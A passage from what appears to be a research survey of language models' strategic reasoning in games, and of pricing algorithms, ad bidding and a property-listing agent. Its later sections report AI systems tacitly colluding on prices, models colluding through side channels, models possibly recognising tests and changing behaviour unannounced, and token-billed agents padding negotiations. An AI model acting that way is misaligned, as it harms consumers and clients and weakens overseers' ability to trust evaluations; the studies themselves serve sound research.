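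The larger models chose the best response more often in the hardest version than in the easiest. The payoffs and the opponent's past moves were enough to choose well, so the models may not have needed to identify the type. They still played well below their potential. Llama 3.1 70B closed about a third of the gap between random play and the best possible play, and a best response to its decoded beliefs would have closed 96% of the rest.

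The models' beliefs also responded less and less to new evidence as a game went on. By round ten, the match between the decoded beliefs and Bayes' rule had fallen by more than half. Kang's theorem on convergence to equilibrium relies on Bayesian updating over a very long game, so this decline is a reason to doubt that the theorem describes these models.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) gives another example of good play without a correct belief. When the opponent moved at random, the model identified it only 26% of the time but chose the best action 87% of the time. The best action was to defect in every round, which the model already tended to do when it was unsure. Against tit-for-tat, the best response is to cooperate. The model ended almost half of those rounds with the wrong belief, and it learned to cooperate only when its belief was right.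 Tests of beliefs should therefore use opponents against whom a wrong belief leads to a worse action.

A model's stated belief can also be a poor guide to what it does. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) tested open models, including versions of Qwen and Mistral, in two small poker games and Dark Hex, a board game in which players cannot see each other's pieces. It compared every action with the best response to the model's stated belief and with the best response to the belief that a Bayesian would hold about an opponent playing the equilibrium. Overall, the actions fitted both about equally well, and they did not follow the stated belief more often when it was more accurate. Sobotka and colleagues found that models hold better information internally than they report, but these actions give no sign that the models used it.

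Training can improve a model's play without improving its beliefs about its opponent. In *Beyond Successful Play*, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on records of hide-and-seek games raised its payoffs in both roles against the opponent it had trained on, but its reports of what that opponent believed were still less accurate than always answering 50%. Larger models did not reliably play better. As the seeker, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lost 4.9 points per 50-round match, and the 72-billion-parameter version lost 13. The earlier finding that GPT-5.4 acts well on a correct belief rests on only 54 decisions in each condition, from six matches.

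### Games that distinguish depths of reasoning

Economists often use someone's choice in a game to estimate how many steps ahead they reason, but many games are unsuitable for this because different levels of reasoning lead to the same choice. In a simple haggling game, for instance, a level-0 player claims some of the items, a level-1 player claims the rest, and a level-2 player claims the same items as the level-0 player. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) therefore built four games in which each level, up to 9 or 10, leads to a different action.

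One of these has five players in a ring, who each ask for an amount from 1 to 20. A player gains an extra 10 for asking for exactly 3 less than the neighbour on the left, and an extra 3 for asking for exactly 7 more than the neighbour on the right. A level-0 player asks for 20, and players at successively higher levels ask for 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. The sequence goes up as well as down, so a model cannot get it right by subtracting the same number each time.

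Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B against opponents at levels 0 to 9. In one condition the prompt described the opponent's level, and in the other the model received 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table gives the range of the four models' scores.

| Game | Correct when the prompt describes the level | Correct after seeing past moves |
|---|---|---|
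| Modified 11–20 game | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Ring game | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| All-pay auction (losers also pay their bids) | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Nash demand game | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |

Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score in every game in the first condition, but it was within one level of the right answer at least 91% of the time. It calculated each best response correctly and then took the wrong number of steps, usually one too few. The only problem may be that it started counting from a different point.

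The low scores in the second condition are hard to interpret, because the answer that counted as correct was often not the best response. Zhang and Sarkar drew the past moves from a quantal responder, so they included mistakes, but the scoring assumed an opponent who makes none. In the Nash demand game, two players each claim between 1 and 20. If the claims add up to 20 or less, both players get what they claimed. Otherwise the lower claimant gets 80% of its claim and the other gets nothing. A level-1 opponent should claim 19, and the scoring counted 18 as the correct reply. But even with the most precise responder in the study, the sampling formula makes the opponent claim 19 only 41% of the time, and almost all its other claims are lower. A claim of 18 then yields 5.9 on average, while a claim of 15 yields 10.5, so a model that learned from the record would be penalised for it.

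This may also explain an error that Zhang and Sarkar found puzzling. In the modified 11–20 game, players receive the amount they ask for, from 50 to 70, plus 24 if they ask for exactly 2 less than the other player. Against the highest-level opponent, who aims for 52, the models usually stated the right belief, but in 64 of 80 trials they asked for 70 instead of 50, the answer counted as correct. But this opponent asks for 52 only about 76% of the time, so asking for 50 yields about 68 on average, less than the guaranteed 70 from asking for 70.

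### The step from standard to reasoning models

*The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2025) compares three standard models (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash) with three early reasoning models (o1-preview, Claude 4 Sonnet with thinking, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking). Kader and Lee collected 100 independent answers from each model in three kinds of game and compared them with data from earlier experiments on people. In the basic guessing game, the reasoning models reasoned at least one or two levels deeper on average. Across the games, the reasoning models often matched or exceeded people. The standard models generally did worse than people, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better in the guessing game.

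Before playing the guessing game, all six models answered questions about its rules correctly and found good replies when the prompt stated the other players' numbers. The standard models could therefore evaluate actions but were weak at predicting what the others would do. They improved with feedback over ten rounds, though more slowly than the reasoning models. Kader and Lee note that later standard models may have learned to reason strategically from the output of reasoning models, so the gap may not have lasted. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) tested six models in rock, paper, scissors and the prisoner's dilemma. It found that reasoning models could calculate an equilibrium in clear-cut games but had trouble when they needed to infer what the opponent was thinking.

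Deeper reasoning is not always better, as the Danish competition showed. A more useful test is whether a model can beat real people, which *BehaviorBench* (2026) measures using records of human play in the guessing game.

### Cooperation across models and generations

By early 2026, models from different companies had become fairly similar in depth of reasoning, but still differed widely in how often they cooperated. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, collected 826,990 decisions from 25 models in 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time, GPT-5.4 48.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. A model's cooperation rate was a poor predictor of its successors' rates. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose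 from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3.

One situation in Affonso's repeated games tests rationality without requiring knowledge of the players' beliefs. It is the last round of a prisoner's dilemma that the players knew would last ten rounds. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so cooperation is a dominated action. People still cooperate there about 10 to 20% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth, which is a sensible plan for a player who expects others to cooperate until someone defects. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of last rounds, so it either failed to reason from the payoffs in the prompt or was pursuing something other than those payoffs.

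*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 models in 1,535 scenarios, many of which also have payoffs that conflict with the common good. The scenarios are based on entries in a database of AI risks, and each has the structure of a simple two-player game. One is a prisoner's dilemma in which two rival states each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. Each model played both sides, and its score is the share of cases in which it reached the highest total payoff. The average score was 61% overall and 47% in the prisoner's dilemma. A player that cares only about its own payoff can score low in the prisoner's dilemma and still be rational. The following table compares these scores with the same models' chess ratings from *Game Arena* (2026).

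| Model | Best joint outcome, prisoner's dilemma | Best joint outcome, all games | Chess rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 87% | 236 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 79% | 189 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66% | 67% | 525 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 63% | 933 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 63% | 1297 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 46% | 1325 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 35% | 632 |

The two Claude models reached the best joint outcomes most often but were the weakest at chess, so neither ability is a reliable guide to the other.

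Cobben and colleagues also changed the games to encourage better outcomes. A mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points. Other changes led to more crashes in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Contracts between the players raised the share of crashes from 6% to 38%, and messages raised it to 26%, because models that expected the other side to swerve often drove straight on. Driving straight on is the best response to that belief, but it led to a crash when both sides reasoned this way.

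Cuhel, Za and Panos, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. They found that models cooperate with copies of themselves because they expect the copies to make the same choice. The models cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices were equally correlated with their own. This resembles the evidential reasoning of Meulemans and colleagues' agents, and means some models may cooperate even when cooperation is dominated.

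When Cuhel and colleagues instructed the models to be "rational", different model families responded in opposite ways, possibly because causal and evidential decision theory disagree about what is rational when a model plays against a copy of itself. A developer who wants rational behaviour therefore needs to specify it more exactly. Cuhel and colleagues could also forecast a model's behaviour in new scenarios after observing it in five to ten others. Their method explained only 51% of the variation on average, but that is still useful for screening a model before release.

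### Tournaments and "strategic intelligence"

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, argue that language models can reason about goals in competitive settings. They ran seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments between well-known strategies, such as tit-for-tat, and small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models made almost 32,000 decisions and explained each one. Every tournament had five phases, and after each phase the more successful players multiplied while the less successful ones died out. The main variable was the chance that a match would end after each round. The table gives the share of moves on which two of the models cooperated.

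| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's response fits the incentives. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5. A player who defects against a cooperator therefore gains 2 points, but may lose 2 in every later round if the other retaliates. When each round has a 10% chance of being the last, the match continues for nine more rounds on average, so the expected loss from retaliation is 18 points. When the chance is 75%, the average falls to a third of a round and the expected loss to 0.67 points. In the 75% tournament, Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, while GPT-4o mini died out by the third phase.

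This is some evidence of incentive awareness, because the model changed its behaviour when the incentives changed. But Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and "defect if the game is short" is textbook advice. In most tournaments the language models survived, but their numbers grew little. When the two models in the table played matches with a 10% chance of ending after each round, a simple Bayesian program grew from 2 players to 7, while Gemini stayed at 2 and GPT-4o mini reached 3. The program considers only four strategies its opponent might be using and plays the best response to the most likely one.

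### Models of late 2026

Most results for the newest models are ratings and win rates, which do not separate a model's beliefs from its choices. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) ranked 39 models after 147,015 episodes of board games, poker, bargaining and word games. Gemini 4 Carbon reached the top of the scale on all six skills, which include reasoning about beliefs and social reasoning. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall rating, but Opus 5 was better at most board games, while Sol was better at bargaining and won 118 of their 200 poker games. In the games where it did better, each model also wrote about two to three times as much reasoning per turn as the other, so the difference may reflect effort more than a special ability to understand opponents.

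In *TextCraft* (2026), a strategy game played entirely in text, GPT-6 Astra won 96 of its 100 games. Anthropic's Fable beat it three times by identifying the units Astra had built, naming their counter in its reasoning, and ordering that unit. Gemini Flash won its fights against Astra with the same kind of unit by taking terrain and attack range into account. Fable adapted to its opponent's actions, but it did not have to infer its opponent's goal, because every player's goal is to win.

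### Familiar games and changes of wording

A model that plays a famous game well may be repeating what it has read. Zhang and Sarkar cite work in which performance dropped sharply when random payoff tables replaced named games, and other work in which models kept playing the well-known strategy after experimenters changed the payoffs. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that random match lengths and unfamiliar opponents make memorisation of little use in their tournaments. Their argument is not entirely convincing, since economists have published a great deal about prisoner's dilemmas of uncertain length. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli's unlabelled game is better evidence against memorisation, because the models did well in it without a story or published solution to rely on.

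Wording can also change a model's choice when the game stays the same. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) examined how the story around a game and its payoffs each affect GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Newer models are also sensitive to these details. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to their stories, models reached the best joint outcome in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken less often, by an average of 10.6 percentage points. When they removed the stories and left only the payoffs, models played the equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma 91% of the time. In coordination games, shuffling the order of the options reduced success by 10.5 percentage points, because many models had coordinated by picking the first option.

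Stronger models also make mistakes. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested models in second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding exactly what the item is worth to you is never worse than any other bid, whatever the others do. Claude Sonnet 5 always bid this way under the usual description. When the experimenters restated the same rules as a menu, its bids were off by 8.7 on average, while GPT-5 continued to bid correctly. In some of the written plans behind the errors, the models reasoned well but misidentified the game, giving a valid proof about a different auction.

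### Explanations and payoffs

Many of these studies infer what a model believed from its written reasoning. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that their models' stated reasoning influenced their moves, because models that discussed the length of the match or the opponent's strategy played differently. But the same habit could produce both the explanation and the move, without one causing the other. Zhang and Sarkar found that each of their models was more accurate in trials where it wrote about what the opponent expected of it. Yet Sonnet 4.6, which did so in only 6% of trials, was the most accurate of the four overall in that condition. To establish a cause, an experimenter would have to change the reasoning and see whether the move changes.

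Asking a model in advance what it would do is a poor substitute for observing its behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions about their own behaviour with what they did in nine evaluations, and found a correlation of only 0.04. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but questions about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour just as well. A model's prediction about itself is therefore mostly a prediction about AI assistants. A model may also recognise a test and change its behaviour without saying so in its written reasoning. Cobben and colleagues found signs of this in only 0.34% of the reasoning they checked, but that does not rule it out.

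A more basic difficulty is that the model may not pursue the payoffs the experimenter writes into the prompt. *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) estimates how precisely models respond to payoffs in four games. However, choices reveal only the product of precision and payoffs, so a low estimate could mean that the model reasons badly or that it gives the points little weight.

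The same ambiguity affects the last-round cooperation in Affonso's study, which used the same payoffs as Payne and Alloui-Cros. Suppose a model gives the other player's payoff 70% as much weight as its own. If the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 0.7 × 3 = 5.1 to the model and defecting is worth 5. If the other player defects, cooperating is worth 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 and defecting is worth 1 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.7. Cooperation is better in both cases, so although it looks irrational under the payoffs in the prompt, it is the only rationalisable action under the model's own preferences. A tester could check this explanation by raising the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 5 to 6. A model with these preferences would now defect if it expected the other player to cooperate, while a model that cooperates out of habit would keep cooperating.

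## Evidence from pricing, auctions and marketing

A language model may give little weight to the points in a laboratory game, but a firm that lets an algorithm set its prices can gain or lose real money. Markets could therefore provide better evidence of how algorithms respond to incentives, but there is little of it so far. Only two of the main studies discussed here use data from real markets, one on German petrol stations and the other on advertisers on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. In both, the researchers had to guess what kind of algorithm was in use. The rest are simulations, apart from an experiment in which people compared property listings but bought nothing.

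### Pricing algorithms in a simulated market

Competition authorities worry that pricing algorithms could learn to keep prices high without any agreement between the firms that use them. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tests this in a simulated market with two competing products. Each product costs €1 to make, and customers can choose to buy neither. If the firms competed only once, each would charge about €1.47 in equilibrium, while a monopolist that owned both products would charge about €1.92. The table gives the profits implied by the model, per 100 potential customers.

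| Prices | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge €1.47 | €22.3 | €22.3 |
| Both charge €1.92 | €33.7 | €33.7 |
| First charges €1.66, second €1.92 | €41.2 | €20.1 |

Each firm used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The algorithm chooses from 15 prices and remembers only the previous round. It therefore keeps 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 estimates, one for each price it could charge after each pair of earlier prices. After every round it updates one of them:

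$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big].$$

Here $s$ is the pair of prices in the previous round, $a$ is the price the algorithm chose, $\pi$ is the profit it made, and $s'$ is the new pair of prices. $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\delta$, normally 0.95, is the weight on the next round. The algorithm usually picks the price with the highest estimate, and it experiments less over time. It has no information about its rival's costs or profits.

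Depending on the settings, the algorithms ended up earning 70 to 90% of the extra profit they would have made by charging the monopoly price. They learned to respond to a price cut by lowering their prices for a while, then gradually raising them back to the old level. Learning was slow, taking an average of 850,000 rounds with mid-range settings.

### Why high prices do not show irrational play

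If the firms met only once, no rational firm would charge €1.92. Prices below cost are dominated because they lose money on every sale. Against a rival that charges at least €1, the best reply is between €1.32 and €1.80, so iterated elimination removes all other prices. The next round leaves prices between €1.41 and €1.61, and further rounds converge to €1.47.

When the firms meet repeatedly, €1.92 can be a best response. Suppose each firm charges €1.92 until the other undercuts it, and €1.47 from then on. A firm that undercuts gains about €7.50 per 100 customers once, then loses about €11.40 in every later round. Keeping the price high is therefore worthwhile if the firm values the next round at least 40% as much as the current one. Charging €1.47 in every round is also an equilibrium, and so are many price paths in between. Even more outcomes are rationalisable, because the firms' beliefs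 about each other need not be correct. For example, one firm may charge €1.92 in the hope of cooperation while the other charges €1.47 because it expects none.

High or low prices don't prove that a firm is irrational or that it reasons about its rivals. A program that ignores rivals can also charge too much. Calvano and colleagues cite work on revenue management systems that leave competitors out when they estimate demand, and so underestimate how many customers a higher price will drive away. In another study they cite, by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, short-sighted algorithms with no memory restricted output even more than algorithms that could remember and punish rivals. An algorithm without memory can't punish rivals, so its high prices look more like a failure to learn than like collusion.

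Calvano and colleagues had built the algorithms themselves, so they could investigate further. When they lowered the weight on the next round to 0.35, the algorithms' share of the extra monopoly profit fell from over 80% to 16%. Algorithms without memory also gained little. At one setting, the researchers calculated the best response to each algorithm's final strategy. Both algorithms were playing best responses in about half of the runs, and on average an algorithm lost only 0.2% by not playing its best response. Charging high prices was therefore close to optimal, though the algorithms often did less well in situations that had rarely come up.

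This is good evidence that programs can learn to play well against each other without being incentive-aware. A Q-learning algorithm treats its rival's last price as just another part of the environment.

### Language models as price setters

Q-learning takes too long to train to be practical for most firms, but a language model needs no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in the same simulated market for 300 rounds. Each model could see up to 100 past rounds and leave itself notes for the next round, but the two could communicate only through their prices. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation.

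Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts, which differed by only a few lines. In one they repeated that profit was the goal, and in the other they encouraged exploration and noted that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices rose above the one-round equilibrium with both prompts. The profit-focused prompt led to higher prices, sometimes even above the monopoly level, and to profits close to the maximum. They also report that the findings hold for GPT-5.2, a much stronger model.

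The models' notes provide some evidence of reasoning about rivals. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to an early round, replaced a model's plans with a warning about price wars, and let it choose again. The warning raised its price by about 4 cents on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. The researchers also erased the model's other notes in both cases, but this alone can't explain the opposite effects. Unlike a model's own explanation of its choice, the experiment is evidence that the reasoning affected the price.

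The fear of a price war may not have been justified. With the prompt that stressed profit, when one model's price was 10 cents lower, the other's next price was on average only about 1 cent lower. Because prices also tended to persist, a permanent cut of 10 cents would eventually lower the rival's price by about 2 cents. If both firms started at €1.92, the one that made this cut would then earn about €37 per 100 customers instead of €33.70. The models may have reacted more strongly to large cuts than these averages suggest. If they did not, they kept prices high to avoid retaliation that would have been slight. Such prices can be rationalisable, but they are not an equilibrium.

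A merchant who uses a language model to set prices may not know that it could collude. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, it replied that it would not. They also cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs, in which language models that had other ways to communicate used those channels to collude.

### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations must report their prices to a public database, so economists can track prices at every station. Pricing software that uses machine learning became widely available there in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) was the first study of how such software affects competition in a real market.

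The researchers did not know which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. As Clark and Ershov (2023) explain in a summary of the study, they tracked four signs:

- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how quickly it reacted to competitors
- how strongly it responded to changes in the price of crude oil
- how strongly it responded to local weather

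A station counted as a user of the software if the sharpest changes in at least two of these measures fell within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes occurred in mid-2017, when suppliers were starting to promote the software.

Comparing stations that use the software with those that don't could be misleading, because a station with a better manager might be more likely to buy the software and also earn more. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether a given station would. A brand's head office may subsidise the software for all its stations, regardless of their individual circumstances. This method works only if head office did not make another change at the same time that raised margins.

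| Stations | Change in margin, the gap between retail and wholesale prices |
|---|---|
| All users of the software | About 15% higher |
| Users with no local competitor | No increase |
| Markets with two or three stations, some of them users | No increase |
| Markets with two or three stations, all of them users | Almost 40% higher |

If the software had only predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have benefited too, so the pattern suggests that it weakened competition. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in an early draft, found that margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the software, as one would expect if the algorithms had to learn. The draft used three signs of adoption instead of four, classified about 30% of stations as users and estimated an overall increase of 9%. Both methods found an increase, but its size depends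 on how one guesses who used the software.

In markets where every station used the software, stations became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. Fast matching makes undercutting less attractive because the extra sales last for minutes instead of days. But a program could do this by following a fixed rule to match every cut, without any information about what its competitors earn. Economists have also shown that competition between pricing algorithms can raise prices without collusion. Suppliers reveal little about how their software works, and nobody outside the firms knows which stations share a supplier, so researchers can't use the data to distinguish between these explanations. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of the software in use.

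They also suggest testing pricing algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them, and banning pricing rules that support collusion. That is easier when a programmer has written the rule down. A language model has no written rule to inspect, and Fish and colleagues' experiment suggests that a few harmless-looking words in a prompt can change the prices it sets.

### Inferring what a click is worth from advertisers' bids

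On a search engine, advertisers bid for places next to the results and pay only when someone clicks. The search engine ranks them by bid and by a score, and charges each one the lowest bid that would have kept its place. To predict how advertisers would react to new auction rules, the search engine needs to know what a click is worth to them, but it sees only their bids. Economists usually infer this value by assuming that the bids form a Nash equilibrium. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, considered this assumption unrealistic for a market that changes daily and assumed only that advertisers learn well enough to have little regret.

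Let $v$ be the value of a click. For every fixed bid $b'$ that the advertiser could have used throughout, let $\Delta P(b')$ be the number of clicks it would have gained and $\Delta C(b')$ the extra cost. If the advertiser's regret is at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$v\,\Delta P(b') \le \Delta C(b') + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } b'.$$

Suppose an advertiser paid $100 for 100 clicks. A higher bid would have brought 120 clicks for $140, so the extra clicks would have cost $2 each. If the advertiser has no regret about not bidding more, it values a click at $2 or less. A lower bid would have brought 80 clicks for $70, saving $1.50 for each click lost, so if the advertiser has no regret about not bidding less, it values a click at $1.50 or more. Allowing for $5 of regret widens the range to between $1.25 and $2.25. If no value fits the bids, the researcher has to allow for more regret.

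Nekipelov and colleagues call the combinations of value and regret that fit the data the "rationalizable set". Their term differs in meaning from Bernheim and Pearce's because it doesn't require advertisers to hold any beliefs about one another. Their assumption is weaker than equilibrium, but the error shrinks almost as fast with more data. The two rates differ only by a factor that grows with the cube root of the logarithm of the sample size, which is about 2.4 for a million auctions.

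The researchers applied the method to a week of data from nine Bing advertisers in one industry. They chose advertisers who changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour, because these were the most likely to use algorithms. Each advertiser had many listings with separate bids, and for each listing the researchers picked the value that gave the lowest regret relative to the advertiser's profit.

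On average, advertisers bid about 60% of the estimated value of a click. About 30% of listings had almost no regret, or did better than any fixed bid would have done. Among the rest, regret was spread fairly evenly between zero and 40%, which the researchers attribute to advertisers who were still learning. The assumption of little regret therefore fitted only a minority of the listings well. The 60% figure also depends on that assumption, because the true value of the clicks was unknown.

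Experimenters can avoid this problem by telling bidders what they stand to gain. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) applied a version of the method to 120 bidders. For each bidder but one, it found a single value with the lowest regret, though that estimate isn't necessarily accurate. Even an accurate estimate may describe the goals an advertiser gave its bidding program, which can differ from the advertiser's real goals.

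The method makes the observer incentive-aware. A search engine, for example, can predict how advertisers will adapt to a higher minimum bid if it knows what clicks are worth to them. The advertisers need not be incentive-aware themselves, because they can avoid regret just by tracking how well their own bids have done. Low regret does not prove that bids are rationalisable, since agents with no regret may still play dominated actions. In a few listings the average bid was above the estimated value of a click, although bidding above the value is never better than bidding the value itself. Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that the value may have changed during the week.

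### An agent that writes property listings

Jibang Wu's work includes a three-stage agent that uses information about people's preferences to write descriptions of homes for particular buyers. Wu, Yang and colleagues first presented it in *Grounded Persuasive Language Generation for Automated Marketing* (2025), which they later renamed *AI Realtor*.

1. A neural network predicts which attractive features, such as "bright room", the facts about the home support. It gives each feature $j$ a score $s_j$ between 0 and 1.
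2. A language model asks the buyer what matters to them, and the buyer rates the importance of each feature. The agent then favours features for which
$$s_j + c\,(r_j - r_0) \ge \tfrac12,$$
where $r_j$ is the buyer's rating, $r_0$ is a baseline rating and $c$ sets how much the ratings count.
3. The agent looks for features that are rare among comparable homes, and a language model writes the description.

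For instance, if a home scores 0.4 for storage, the agent would normally leave storage out. With $c = 0.1$, it would include storage for a buyer whose rating was at least one point above the baseline.

About 100 people who knew the Chicago housing market each compared ten pairs of descriptions without knowing who or what had written them. Wu and colleagues converted the participants' choices into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess.

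| Source of the description | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Full agent, using GPT-4o | 1318 |
| Agent with the first stage only | 1151 |
| GPT-4o with the facts about the home | 1052 |
| Human estate agents | 947 |

Wu and colleagues report that the full agent beat the human descriptions 70% of the time. The gap of 371 rating points overstates this lead, since it would imply a win rate of 89%. Part of the lead is unrelated to buyers' preferences. The estate agents were writing for everyone, some of their descriptions left out basic facts, and one participant complained that text in capital letters felt like being shouted at. The version with only the first stage rated well above the human descriptions without using buyers' preferences. The remaining gain, from 1151 to 1318, combines the effects of personal preferences and rare features.

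The agent also had an easier task because it asked people what they wanted instead of inferring it from their behaviour. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini some of a participant's earlier choices and comments and had it predict the rest. It was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking has limits too, since some errors occurred because people's choices contradicted their stated preferences.

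The agent's descriptions were at least as accurate as the human ones on facts such as the number of bathrooms. But an accurate description can still mislead by what it leaves out. A buyer who knows that the agent mentions storage whenever it is good should infer that storage is probably poor when the description omits it. The experiment measured which descriptions people preferred. It did not test whether participants made this inference, whether the agent could anticipate it, or whether participants would have visited, bought or been happy with the homes.

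### Agents that trade for people

Some companies already use generative AI to set real prices, including Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu, according to Fish and colleagues. However, the studies described here don't show whether a person gets better terms by using a stronger model, because GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 set prices only for imaginary firms and the property agent did not negotiate.

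*Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) argues that AI agents will eventually have to find and negotiate their own work, although people still make most of these decisions for them. The paper offers a mathematical model but no data. In the model, an agent decides which jobs to accept and how much computing power to devote to each. It can't see how capable its competitors are or how hard they will try, so it must infer both from their reputations.

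Clients, like used-car buyers, lack information about quality, so good agents may leave the market as the owners of good used cars do. Reputation can prevent this if past results are visible and predict future ones. But benchmark scores, which often serve as an AI agent's reputation, can be a poor guide to how it performs in a real job.

An agent's incentives may also conflict with those of the person it works for. Zhang and colleagues point out that many AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text, and so earn more when their models write longer answers. If an agent takes thirty messages to negotiate a deal it could have reached in ten, a client who pays by the token and sees only the final agreement can't tell that the other twenty were unnecessary. To judge the agent's work, the client would need to consider what the company stands to gain.
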